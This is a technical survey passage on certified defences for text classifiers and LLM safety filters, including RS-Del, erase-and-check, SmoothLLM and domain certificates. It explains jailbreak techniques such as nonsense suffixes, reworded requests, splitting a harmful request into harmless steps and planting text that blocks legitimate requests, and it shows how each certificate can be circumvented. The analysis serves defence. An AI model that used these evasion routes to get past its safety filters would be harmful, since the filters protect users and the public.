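A certificate for substitutions can also cover edits that change a text's meaning. *RS-Del* gives the example "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". If a sentiment classifier's answer for "He likes cat" is certified against one substitution, the classifier must give all three sentences the same label, so at least one label is wrong. Ye and colleagues avoided this by allowing the attacker only to swap words for synonyms from a fixed list. Their noise also replaces words with random synonyms, so two texts that differ only by listed synonyms produce many of the same noisy copies. This threat model is closer to what people mean by a harmless change, but it excludes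 added words and typing errors.

### Random deletion

The RS-Del method makes its noisy copies by deleting each word independently with a fixed probability, p.

Deleting words from two texts that differ by a few edits often leaves the same text. For example, "claim your free prize today" and "claim your free gift today" become identical once "prize" and "gift" are deleted, and they stay identical if the same further words are deleted from both.

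Now suppose p is 0.9 for a longer email, the classifier labels 97% of the remainders "spam", and the attacker replaces one word. The noise deletes that word with probability 0.9, and the classifier then receives the same remainders as before. The word survives with probability 0.1. In the worst case, the classifier labeled all of the remainders containing the original word "spam" and labels none of those containing the replacement "spam". The share labeled "spam" is therefore at least 0.97 − 0.1 = 0.87.

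The other kinds of edit can't lower the share as much. If the attacker inserts a word, the share is at least 0.9 × 0.97, or 0.873. If the attacker deletes one, it is at least (0.97 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.967.

After r edits of any kind, the share can have fallen by at most 1 − p^r, because p^r is the chance that the noise removes r particular words. For the email, this gives:

| Edits | Lowest possible share of spam votes |
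|---|---|
| 1 | 0.870 |
| 3 | 0.699 |
| 6 | 0.501 |
| 7 | 0.448 |

The certificate covers six edits. Even a unanimous vote could not certify seven, because 0.9⁷ is less than one half. Deleting more words raises the maximum to 13 edits at a 95% deletion rate and 138 at 99.5%, but leaves the classifier fewer words to use.

The general proof uses the longest common subsequence of the two texts, which is the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order. Every remainder made only of those words can come from either text. The Neyman-Pearson argument would give the best possible bound, but Huang and colleagues found it intractable for edit distance, so their bound is valid but may be smaller than necessary.

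Noise that only deletes words can protect against insertions, because the proof requires only that similar texts produce similar distributions of noisy copies, and deletion alone achieves that. Deletion also shortens the inputs, so each run of the classifier takes less compute.

### Results on malware and text

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on MalConv, a network that reads a program file as a sequence of bytes and decides whether it is malicious. With a deletion rate of 99.5%, certified accuracy was 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes, while ordinary accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, one below the maximum possible at that deletion rate, so the deletion rate, rather than a divided vote, limited the radius for a typical file. At a rate of 99.9%, the median rose to 688 bytes, but accuracy dropped to 83.7%.

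A change of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file, but an edit of that size could evade most of a widely used set of hand-written detection rules. When Huang and colleagues ran those rules on real files, fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches. However, four of six published attacks produced files well outside the certified distance when allowed unlimited edits.

For ordinary text, the best deletion rate depends on length. A long review may still be recognisable after losing 95% of its words, while a short one may not. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore raise the rate for longer texts. Their rule for a text of n words is

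deletion rate = max(p_min, 1 − k/n)

so a long text keeps about k words on average, whatever its length. For film reviews, k was 23 and p_min was 90%. A review of 1,000 words then has a rate of 97.7%. A fixed rate of 97.7% could certify up to 29 edits, compared with six at 90%.

Varying the deletion rate creates the same danger as varying σ between images, because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the noise. AdaptDel's proof accounts for this by comparing the original and edited texts, each at its own rate. Since the rate depends only on length, the certifier can check each way of dividing r edits into insertions, deletions and substitutions instead of every nearby text. Six edits give 28 cases.

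The table compares a fixed rate of 90% with AdaptDel and with AdaptDel+, which searches for a good rate for each range of lengths. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy and the average certified radius in words, counting wrong answers as zero.

| Task | No smoothing | Fixed rate | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
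| IMDB film reviews | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| Spam emails | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

AdaptDel's radii are 14% to 32% larger than those for the fixed rate. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the radius on spam and news, but much of that gain probably comes from deleting more words overall. Plain AdaptDel with a minimum deletion rate of 95% reaches a radius of 11.58 on spam and 9.64 on news, with higher accuracy than AdaptDel+ on both.

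These certificates are also less certain than the usual ones for images. Each has up to a 5% chance of being false, compared with 0.1% in most of Cohen and colleagues' experiments.

The spam emails have 228 words on average, so even the largest average radius covers changes to only about one word in twenty, but a spammer can rewrite the whole message. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for attacks that preserve a text's meaning.

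### Erase-and-check

Malware authors gain only by making malicious files look harmless, so a detector can strengthen the guarantee for malicious files by weakening the one for harmless files. To do this, it labels a file malicious even when only a minority of the votes are for that label. Lowering the threshold in this way raised RS-Del's median certified radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes with no loss of accuracy. By the formula above, certifying 582 bytes requires a threshold of at most about 5% of the votes.

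Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, applied an extreme form of this idea to safety filters, which are classifiers that label a prompt or a reply as harmful or safe. Many jailbreaks add a string of nonsense to a harmful request, and this string can also fool a filter. Kumar and colleagues trained a filter based on DistilBERT, a small language model, that flagged every unaltered harmful prompt in their test. An automated attack then got all of the harmful prompts past the filter by adding 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

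Their defence, erase-and-check, works as follows for text added at the end:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on the remainder. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Flag the prompt as harmful if the filter flagged any of these texts. Otherwise, let it through.

If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful prompt P, one of the remainders that erase-and-check tests is P itself, so if the filter flags P, erase-and-check flags the altered prompt. This guarantee holds for any filter and requires no noise or voting. If the filter's answers are random, the chance that erase-and-check flags the altered prompt is at least the chance that the filter flags P.

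The same proof works wherever the attacker adds tokens, as long as the procedure tries every possible erasure. For a received prompt of n tokens, the number of remainders is d for a suffix, about nd for one inserted block, and on the order of n^d for tokens scattered through the prompt. Here are the exact numbers for a prompt of 40 tokens.

| Where the added tokens may be | d = 3 | d = 6 | d = 20 |
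|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | 117 | 225 | 610 |
| Scattered | 10,700 | 4.6 million | 619 billion |

With the DistilBERT filter on one graphics card, checking for a block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds, even though the test prompts averaged only about 14 tokens. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) criticises the method for covering only attacks of limited length and for a computing cost it calls exponential. The cost is exponential for scattered tokens, but for a suffix the number of checks grows only in proportion to d.

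Checking only a random sample of the remainders is faster. With a 30% sample, the procedure still caught more than 90% of the automated attacks, but the proof no longer applies because the sample may not include the original prompt.

### What the 92% measures

Kumar and colleagues also used Llama 2, a general-purpose language model from 2023, as the filter, instructing it to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". This version certifiably flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. With d = 20 and text added at the end, it let through 97% of safe prompts. The DistilBERT version certifiably flagged all 120 harmful prompts kept out of training and let through 98% of safe prompts in the same setting.

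The certified figure is the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, so it can be computed without running an attack, and it is the same for every d and for all three kinds of insertion. It therefore measures how well Llama 2 recognised the requests in AdvBench as written. If someone phrases a harmful request in a way the filter misses, erase-and-check gives no guarantee of catching it. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who changes the words of the request itself instead of adding to them.

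A filter that flagged everything would have a certified accuracy of 100%, so accuracy on safe prompts matters just as much. That accuracy does depend on d, because each extra check can raise a false alarm. If each check wrongly flagged a safe text 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, 20 checks would block 2% of safe prompts, 610 would block 46% and 10,700 would block nearly all of them. Real checks are not independent, since the remainders resemble each other, but Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts still fell faster for inserted blocks than for suffixes.

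Kumar and colleagues reduced false alarms by training DistilBERT to treat shortened versions of safe prompts as safe. They told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was unclear or incomplete. Neither measure helps when the shortened prompt is itself a harmful request. "Explain how to build a bomb shelter" is a safe prompt, but without its last word it becomes a request that a good filter should flag. Few of the safe prompts in the test were this close to a harmful request. ChatGPT wrote them, and they included requests to explain supply and demand and to describe the life of Marie Curie.

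### Comparison with majority voting

Kumar and colleagues compared erase-and-check with a version closer to ordinary smoothing, which checks the same texts but flags the prompt only if a majority of them look harmful. If the attacker adds *a* tokens at the end, *a* of the checked texts still contain some of those tokens, and in the worst case the filter passes all of them. This version can therefore guarantee that a harmful prompt is flagged only if *a* is at most *d*/2, or 10 tokens when *d* is 20.

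The actual limit is often lower because shortening a harmful request can make it harmless. If the filter flags only s of the texts made from the original prompt, majority voting can certify at most s − 1 added tokens. On 50 AdvBench prompts, majority voting's best possible certified accuracy was well below that of erase-and-check.

Erase-and-check does better because it needs the filter to flag only one text, but it gives no protection to safe prompts. Kumar and colleagues argue that users have no reason to make their own safe prompts look harmful. That is reasonable for text users type themselves, but a language model may also read web pages and documents by other people, and someone could plant a harmful-looking sentence in these to block a legitimate request.

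### Later work on filters

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used smoothing to certify a filter against changes to the prompt's words. They average the filter's harmfulness score over many randomly altered copies of the prompt and prove that the average stays above a threshold under such changes. The proof uses the same fractional knapsack argument as for Gaussian noise.

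For random masking, this gives the bound from earlier in this section, a loss of at most 1 − β^d. Chen and colleagues also analysed noise that replaces tokens with random ones from the model's vocabulary. For the same starting score, this noise certifies at least as much as masking, but its advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows.

With random replacement, a filter based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 token substitutions on AdvBench. A filter based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41 when the attacker could change only tokens in a padded region after the prompt. Both radii are much smaller than the 20-token suffixes that erase-and-check can handle. Random replacement can cover substitutions in the request itself, which erase-and-check does not, but rephrasing usually alters more than two tokens.

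In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) worked with the list of numbers that a filter computes just before its final score, rather than with distances between texts, which they consider a poor guide to meaning. They drew a box around the lists for 10,000 toxic texts and asked whether the filter would flag every point in the box. The final score rises with a weighted sum of the numbers, so it is easy to calculate the lowest score in the box exactly by taking the end of each number's range that lowers the sum.

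Kezins and colleagues trained three filters, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and none passed. Dividing the texts into clusters with a smaller box around each didn't help. They found that some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the flagging thresholds of 0.37 to 0.80, so no valid certificate could have covered a region that included those texts. A box also contains many points that no real text produces, and a failure at only those points could be harmless.

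They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the same points and calculated how much of each distribution the filter would flag. At the standard thresholds, it would flag 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures apply to texts drawn at random from the fitted distribution, but an attacker would search for texts that the filter misses.

The Llama filter had flagged all 100 toxic texts in a separate test before it missed some of the 10,000. Erase-and-check with DistilBERT got its perfect score on a similarly small sample of 120 prompts. At 95% confidence, that score is consistent with missing up to about 2.5% of prompts from the same source, and it gives no bound for harmful requests from other sources.

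## Certificates for what a language model writes

Smoothing proofs apply directly to a safety filter because it gives each prompt a label. A language model rarely writes the same reply twice, even to the same prompt, so a hundred altered copies of a prompt might produce a hundred different replies with one vote each. The vote then has no winner, so a second function must first reduce each reply to one of two values.

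In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) call this function JB. JB(R) is 1 if the reply R counts as a jailbreak, meaning that it contains content the model should have refused to write, and 0 otherwise. A person, another language model, a trained classifier or a simple search for certain phrases can serve as JB. Any guarantee built this way applies to JB's output, which can be wrong when the judge is automated.

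### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly alter q% of the characters in each.
2. Run the language model on every copy and apply JB to the replies.
3. If more than half of the replies are jailbreaks, return one of them. Otherwise, return one of the replies that is not a jailbreak.

The method relies on one kind of attack being easy to disrupt. The attack adds a string of nonsense to a harmful request. Without a defence, it worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna, an open model from 2023, and 51% of requests to Llama 2. Randomly changing about a tenth of the characters in the nonsense could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%.

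Let α be the probability that the reply to one altered copy is not a jailbreak. The copies are independent, so the probability that SmoothLLM returns a reply that is not a jailbreak is

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

where t is the number of such replies and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. For N = 10 and α = 0.8, the terms from t = 5 to t = 10 are

0.0264 + 0.0881 + 0.2013 + 0.3020 + 0.2684 + 0.1074 ≈ 0.994

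The vote therefore raises the chance of a safe reply from 80% to 99.4%. But it lowers that chance when α is low. If α is 0.3, for example, the chance falls to 15% with ten copies and 5% with twenty.

If JB could reliably recognise harmful content, voting would be unnecessary. A system could run the model once and replace any reply with JB = 1 by a refusal, and it would never fail as measured by JB. Voting makes more sense when JB is crude and mainly detects whether the model refused. Such a JB also gives 1 to helpful answers to ordinary questions, so a system that blocked every reply with JB = 1 would be useless. SmoothLLM still answers ordinary questions because the model usually answers most of the altered copies.

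### Where α comes from

For images, CERTIFY measures the vote share at the input it receives, and the smoothing theorem limits how far any permitted change can lower that share. SmoothLLM's certificate has no equivalent of that theorem. Robey and colleagues instead calculate α from an assumption about the attack. They call a nonsense suffix k-unstable if changing at least k of its characters always makes the jailbreak fail and changing fewer never does.

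Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which the last s are the suffix, and each copy alters M characters. The probability that exactly i of the altered characters fall in the suffix is

C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

(The original paper prints C(M, i) instead of C(s, i), which looks like a mistake.) Adding up the cases with at least k real changes gives α. The calculation also allows for the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character.

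The attacks on Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Here is the certificate for such a prompt with ten copies, 16 characters altered in each, and replacements drawn from an alphabet of 100 characters.

| Assumed k | α | Probability of a safe reply |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

The model, the prompt and the defence are the same in every row, and only the assumption changes. The proof doesn't establish which row's assumption holds. A defender could measure α by running the model on altered copies of an attack, but the result would apply only to that attack, and an attacker could look for a suffix with a larger k.

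The assumption also treats the request itself as unchanged, but SmoothLLM alters characters throughout the prompt. Garbling a harmful request probably makes a jailbreak less likely, but the proof doesn't establish that.

In tests with more than six copies and random character replacement, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of the nonsense attack, which it was designed to stop, to below 1% on both models. Robey and colleagues also built an attack on a differentiable approximation of SmoothLLM, and it did no better than the original attack. SmoothLLM halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 of another attack, in which a second language model rewords the request. The certificate does not cover this attack, which has no nonsense suffix to break.

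Altering the prompt also makes the model less useful. With 20 copies, each with 5% of its characters altered, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Robey and colleagues report that a variant avoids the loss on an instruction-following test. It answers the original prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak. As described, this variant would return the jailbroken reply whenever the model refused the altered copies of an attack, so the paper probably states the condition backwards.

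### Allowing some attacks to survive

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption with attacks built from 500 harmful requests, using versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna with 7 billion parameters. The success rate fell steadily as they changed more characters, but it didn't reach zero. For scattered changes to nonsense attacks on Llama 2, they fitted this curve:

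success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The fitted curve levels off at 1.3%, or at 4.3% for changes to a block of consecutive characters. The original assumption that an attack always fails makes a certificate too optimistic if the attack sometimes works, although Kumarappan and Mehrotra call that assumption "overly conservative".

Their replacement, the (k, ε)-unstable assumption, is that at most a fraction ε of altered copies with at least k changes to the suffix still produce a jailbreak. Then α is at least (1 − ε) times the probability that at least k of the altered characters fall in the suffix. Setting ε to zero gives the original assumption.

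In their worked example, an organisation wants a 95% chance of a safe reply and accepts ε = 0.05. The curve for scattered changes drops below 5% at k = 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with a suffix of 100, altering 24 characters gives an α of at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies, for which the formula gives about a 99.998% chance of a safe reply. Even two copies would give 99.5%, because SmoothLLM treats a tie as safe.

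The same calculation fails for block changes. Their curve doesn't drop below 5% until k = 28, and each copy alters only 24 characters.

A more serious difficulty is that the curve averages over many attacks, while the certificate concerns one prompt. An average success rate of 4% could mean that every suffix survives 4% of the time, in which case voting would almost eliminate the risk. It could also mean that 4% of suffixes survive every time. Voting wouldn't stop those, and an attacker who found one could reuse it.

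Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, and they acknowledge that the curves may not hold for other models or attacks. They expect attacks that reword the request to need a larger k. Their certificate is therefore a forecast based on known attacks, but it is more realistic than one that assumes a success rate of zero.

### Hiding words from the model

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (February 2026), Cheng, Yang and colleagues tried to remove the assumption about the attack. Their method hides a random part of the user's message in each copy but leaves the developer's instructions and formatting intact. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on partly hidden prompts so that it would still recognise harmful requests. The method decides whether to refuse or comply by a vote across the copies, and certifies that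 this decision stays the same if an attacker changes up to r tokens of the message.

This is random masking, so the proof should resemble the one for text classifiers. Let ρ be the probability that a copy hides all r changed tokens, and let pA and pB be the vote shares of the leading decision and its rival. The theorem as stated requires

pA − pB > 1 − 2ρ

but its own proof arrives at

pA − pB > 2(1 − ρ)

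The two conditions require very different leads. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens and the attacker changes one, ρ is 0.3. The theorem as stated requires a lead of more than 0.4, while the proof requires more than 1.4, which is impossible because a lead can't exceed 1.

An example in the paper shows that the stated theorem is wrong. The model in the example complies with copies that contain a certain trigger token and refuses all others. The original vote is unanimous, so the theorem certifies the refusal against one change. But once the attacker inserts the trigger, 70% of the copies contain it and the decision changes to compliance.

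The table compares the reported radii with the largest radii the proof allows for the paper's 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence. Accuracy is on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Share of tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

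Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the message, and another table gives an average radius of 14.6 tokens for that setting. Even under the mistaken condition, the certified radius there could be at most 7 tokens. The method has a valid certificate when it hides most of the message, but the model then answers few questions correctly (guessing on MMLU would score 25%).

The defence's measured results don't depend on the theorem. On a test set of 100 kinds of harmful request, keeping 70% of tokens reduced the success rate of a nonsense attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. It is unclear how much this reduces the model's usefulness, because the main results list an accuracy of 94.1% at this setting, while the table above lists 67.9% for what appears to be the same test.

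### Rewriting the altered prompts

For images, a denoiser can clean up noisy copies before they reach the classifier. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) applies this idea to prompts. The method randomly alters characters or words in copies of the prompt, then repairs each copy, for example by spelling correction, paraphrasing or summarising. The model replies to the repaired copies, and a judge sorts the replies into acceptances and refusals. If most are acceptances, the system answers the original prompt.

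The guarantee has the same form as SmoothLLM's. With α now the probability that the model refuses one repaired copy of a harmful prompt, the system refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, Lin and colleagues' bound requires α to be at least 0.89. They call the bound tight, but the exact sum from SmoothLLM shows that 0.70 would be enough. For two copies, which they recommend when speed matters, their formula requires an α above 1, so it gives no guarantee.

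Neither version proves that any real attack meets the condition. Lin and colleagues suggest that α rises with the share q of the prompt that they alter, and write

α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq

where they call L a Lipschitz constant. Lipschitz constants are upper limits, but this inequality needs a lower one. It is therefore a separate assumption that altering more of the prompt always helps by a minimum amount.

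The tests of the defence used harmful requests from AdvBench. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and, in the last column, the percentage of ordinary instructions the model followed. The repaired version uses a small trained network to choose the kind of repair.

| Model and defence | Nonsense suffix | Reworded request | Combined strategies | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
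| Vicuna, none | 95.2 | 98 | 80 | 38.1 |
| Vicuna, SmoothLLM | 8.6 | 52 | 52 | 19.8 |
| Vicuna, with repair | 0 | 20 | 38 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5, none | 19.4 | 32 | 60 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5, SmoothLLM | 12.0 | 24 | 53 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5, with repair | 1.0 | 10 | 38 | 58.0 |

Repairing the copies preserves most of the model's usefulness, whereas SmoothLLM roughly halved it in these tests. Erase-and-check stopped more of the reworded attacks on Vicuna but reduced usefulness about as much as SmoothLLM did. With ten copies, the repaired version took 7.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single run.

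In the fourth column, 38% of the attacks succeeded. If α had been at least 0.89 for all of them, the guarantee should have limited that to about 5%, so α must have been below 0.89 for at least a third of the attacks.

### Images and text together

Some models accept a picture along with the prompt, and an attacker can alter both. A filter has to judge the two together, because a caption such as "Look how many people love you" is harmless by itself but can be cruel next to certain pictures.

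*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a filter of this kind. Because the guarantee covers the filter's "unsafe" label rather than a model's reply, it needs no assumption about how fragile an attack is. The method adds Gaussian noise to the picture and randomly replaces tokens in the part of the text where an attacker might add something. The certificate guarantees that the filter still flags the picture and text after any change to the picture up to a given ℓ2 size, combined with up to d added tokens.

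Separate certificates for the picture and the text don't cover an attacker who changes both. A label with 80% of the votes could survive a picture change or a text change that each removes 20 points, but lose its majority when the attacker makes both changes. The joint proof uses the Neyman-Pearson argument again. Each noisy pair has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the attacked input divided by its probability under the original. This ratio is the picture's ratio multiplied by the text's ratio, and the worst filter keeps the pairs with the lowest ratios.

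The tests used 400 picture-text pairs made from a collection of hateful memes. The filter had passed each picture and each text separately but flagged them together. Among 100 pairs for which at least one method gave a useful certificate, the average text guarantee was 3.07 added tokens, and the average picture radius was 3.76 if the attacker could also add one token. If the attacker could change any token in the text, the average text guarantee fell to 0.33 tokens. On a broader safety benchmark of 1,680 examples, only 7.5% were harmful solely in combination.

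These figures depend on a very low threshold. The smoothed filter flags a pair if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, about one in 21,700, are labeled "unsafe". Delattre and colleagues attacked the smoothed filter directly and raised the share of "safe" votes to about 74% within the certified limits. That would have been enough under an ordinary majority vote, but it was far from the 99.995% needed to get past this filter.

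A low threshold is hard to use in practice because a filter has to estimate the share of "unsafe" votes from samples. If an attack pushed that share down to the threshold, 10,000 copies would contain no "unsafe" votes about 63% of the time. The filter would need about 150,000 copies to find at least one with 99.9% probability. Certifying one pair with 10,000 copies already took about 500 seconds on a fast graphics card.

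The low threshold also makes false alarms more likely, since one mistaken vote in 21,700 is enough to block a harmless pair. The filter's accuracy fell from 100% to 94% with moderate noise on the picture and on any added text, and to 34% with the same noise on the whole text. These figures appear to cover only pairs that the filter originally flagged, so they don't measure how often it would block harmless ones.

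### Limiting the probability of a reply

A different approach is to limit how likely a model is to write a particular reply, whatever the prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, developed this for models with a narrow job, such as a medical chatbot that should not help with tax fraud. Write L(y|x) for the probability that the model L gives the reply y to the prompt x. A model has a domain certificate at level ε if

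L(y|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every forbidden reply y

The guarantee has no radius because it covers every possible prompt.

To achieve it, they train a second, much smaller model only on text about the permitted subject. This guide model, G, gives each reply a probability G(y) without seeing the prompt. The system then works as follows:

1. Sample a reply y from L and count its tokens, n.
2. If L(y|x) is at most 2^(kn) × G(y), return the reply.
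3. Otherwise try again, up to T times in all, and then decline to answer.

Here k sets how strict the check is. A reply can pass only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kn) × G(y), and the system has at most T chances to produce it. The probability that it returns y is therefore at most

T × 2^(kn) × G(y)

The prompt doesn't appear in this limit, so an attacker can't raise it by changing the prompt.

For an off-topic reply of 20 tokens, with k = 5 and T = 1, if G gives each token a probability of 0.001, then G(y) is 10^−60 and the limit is about 10^−30. If the reply is on topic and G gives each token 0.1, the limit is above 1, so it has no effect.

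Llama-3-8B scored 73.4% on medical questions without the restriction, 66.7% with a certificate at ε = 10^−5, and 47.7% with one at ε = 10^−10. Emde and colleagues calculated ε from a finite collection of off-topic replies because nobody can list every forbidden reply.

The certificate limits the probability of each off-topic reply separately, not the total probability of going off topic. With ε = 10^−5, a model could have 100,000 different off-topic replies, each with probability 10^−5, and never stay on topic. Emde and colleagues point out that adding up the limits for all off-topic replies would limit the total, but there are far too many replies to add. They also suggest that a company handling ten requests a second could use ε ≈ 10^−9 to keep off-topic replies to about one a year, but that calculation applies only to one particular reply, not to all off-topic replies together.

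The probability the guide assigns to a reply also doesn't depend on the question. "Once a year" gets the same probability whether the question is about tax returns or about how often to shower, though it is a good answer only to the first. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a small guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. Two on-topic replies, one giving a safe dose of a medicine and the other a dangerous dose, might therefore get nearly the same probability.

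Other methods cover all the bad replies at once, but only for a fixed prompt. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates the probabilities of individual replies and checks whether each reply obeys a stated rule. If the replies checked so far that obey the rule have a total probability of 93%, and those that break it have a total of 2%, then the probability that the model obeys the rule is between 93% and 98%. The remaining 5% consists mostly of replies that are each very unlikely, and sampling also tends to miss violations among such replies.

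Ordinary sampling can show that harmful replies to a prompt are rare, but it gives little information about how rare. If 10,000 replies include no harmful ones, the probability of a harmful reply is below 0.07% with 99.9% confidence, but the lower limit on that probability is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) raises the lower limit by steering the model towards harmful replies and accounting for how probable those replies are without steering.

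The resulting ranges can be wide. *Lumos* (2025) gives lower and upper limits on the probability of a safe reply when each request comes with one of 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks. Across the requests tested, these averaged 39% and 90% for Llama-3.2-3B, and 52% and 76% for Qwen3-4B. For one request to the Llama model, they were 0% and 87%. Even a narrow range would apply only to the sampled mixture of jailbreaks, while an attacker would choose the jailbreak that works best.

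## Why harmful behaviour resists the same kind of guarantee

Smoothing can prove that a label stays constant because three conditions hold. The property is a formula, F(x′) = F(x), that a computer can check without judgement, the inputs lie in a bounded set around one image, and the outputs come from a short list. Rando and colleagues argue that none of these conditions still holds in research on attacking and defending language models, which makes its problems harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier problems with images.

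### Harm has no formula

Like harmful behaviour, "dog" has no formula, but an image certificate doesn't need one because it proves only that the label stays the same when the image changes slightly. We can do the same with prompts. A person marks one prompt as a request the model should refuse, and a method such as erase-and-check guarantees that the filter also flags certain altered versions of it.

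To prove that the model never produces harmful content, we would need a function H that returns 1 for any harmful reply and 0 for any other, and a proof that H returns 0 for every reply the model can give. This is different from proving that the model's output stays constant.

People disagree about which replies are harmful. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that judgements of harm vary with culture and personal values. Many replies also fall between a refusal and clear harm, such as a willing answer with useless instructions. Developers differ too, since some benchmarks count copying copyrighted text as a security failure, while some models aren't trained against it and do it even without an attack. Rando and colleagues note that even with an agreed definition, non-experts struggle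 to tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work.

Researchers therefore replace H with a judge, J, which is usually another language model. Proving that J is 0 for every reply can be very easy, but the proof is only about J. As with SmoothLLM's JB, a system can replace every reply for which J = 1 with a refusal. If J is 0 for the refusal and always gives the same answer to the same text, J is 0 for every final reply, whatever the prompt and whatever the language model does. The proof does not show that H is 0 whenever J is 0, which was the original problem.

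Rando and colleagues call this way of defining harm circular and describe its practical effects. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. Attackers can target the judge itself. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly because both miss the same harmful replies. Schwinn and colleagues cite tests from 2024 in which language-model judges often did only slightly better than guessing.

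Current models are probably better judges, but a low average error rate wouldn't be enough for a guarantee. If a judge misses one harmful reply in 1,000 and its misses are independent, an attacker who gets the model to express the same instructions in 1,000 different ways has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the judge. With 3,000 versions, the chance is 95%.

### A rule for every prompt

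An attack on an image classifier has to stay near the original image. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog isn't an attack, because the right label changes too. The rule "never help with a weapon" puts no such limit on attacks. As Rando and colleagues explain, the model should withhold the content whatever the prompt is, so no prompt is too far from the original to count as an attack. Attackers have used role play, emotional pressure, very long prompts and strings of nonsense.

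Attackers who have the weights can also retrain the model or delete parts of it. This would be pointless against an image classifier, since anyone can make a classifier inaccurate by retraining it. But it can still help someone who wants instructions for a weapon, even if it makes the model worse at other tasks.

It can also be unclear which prompts should count as attacks. Rando and colleagues give the example of "please repeat" followed by harmful text. The model's reply is harmful by most definitions, but the attacker already had the text. A rule that excluded this case would have to measure what the attacker gained, which depends on what the attacker already knew.

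Some guarantees hold for every prompt, even though the set of prompts is unlimited. The judge in the one-line proof provides one, and so does Emde and colleagues' domain certificate, which limits the probability of each off-topic reply. Both work by checking the reply without relying on the prompt.

Some researchers think that language models should be easier to secure than classifiers. The right answer for a classifier depends on the input, since it should label guacamole as guacamole but never label a cat that way, whereas a language model should never explain how to build explosives, whatever the input. Rando and colleagues reply that people can split a harmful request into harmless questions. Suppose a dangerous procedure has four steps, and each is ordinary textbook chemistry. A check on single replies would pass all four. To catch the combination, the check would have to cover sets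 of replies, which might go to different accounts, and it would also have to consider who is asking and why to avoid blocking chemistry students.

### Why counting prompts doesn't measure safety

If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible 20-token suffixes. Erase-and-check can certify a harmful request against all of them with about 20 runs of a filter, as long as the filter flags the request without a suffix.

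Although the defence covers 10¹⁰⁰ altered prompts, an attacker can defeat it with a single prompt that the certificate doesn't cover. If they reword the request in plain language and the filter misses the new version, they don't need a suffix.

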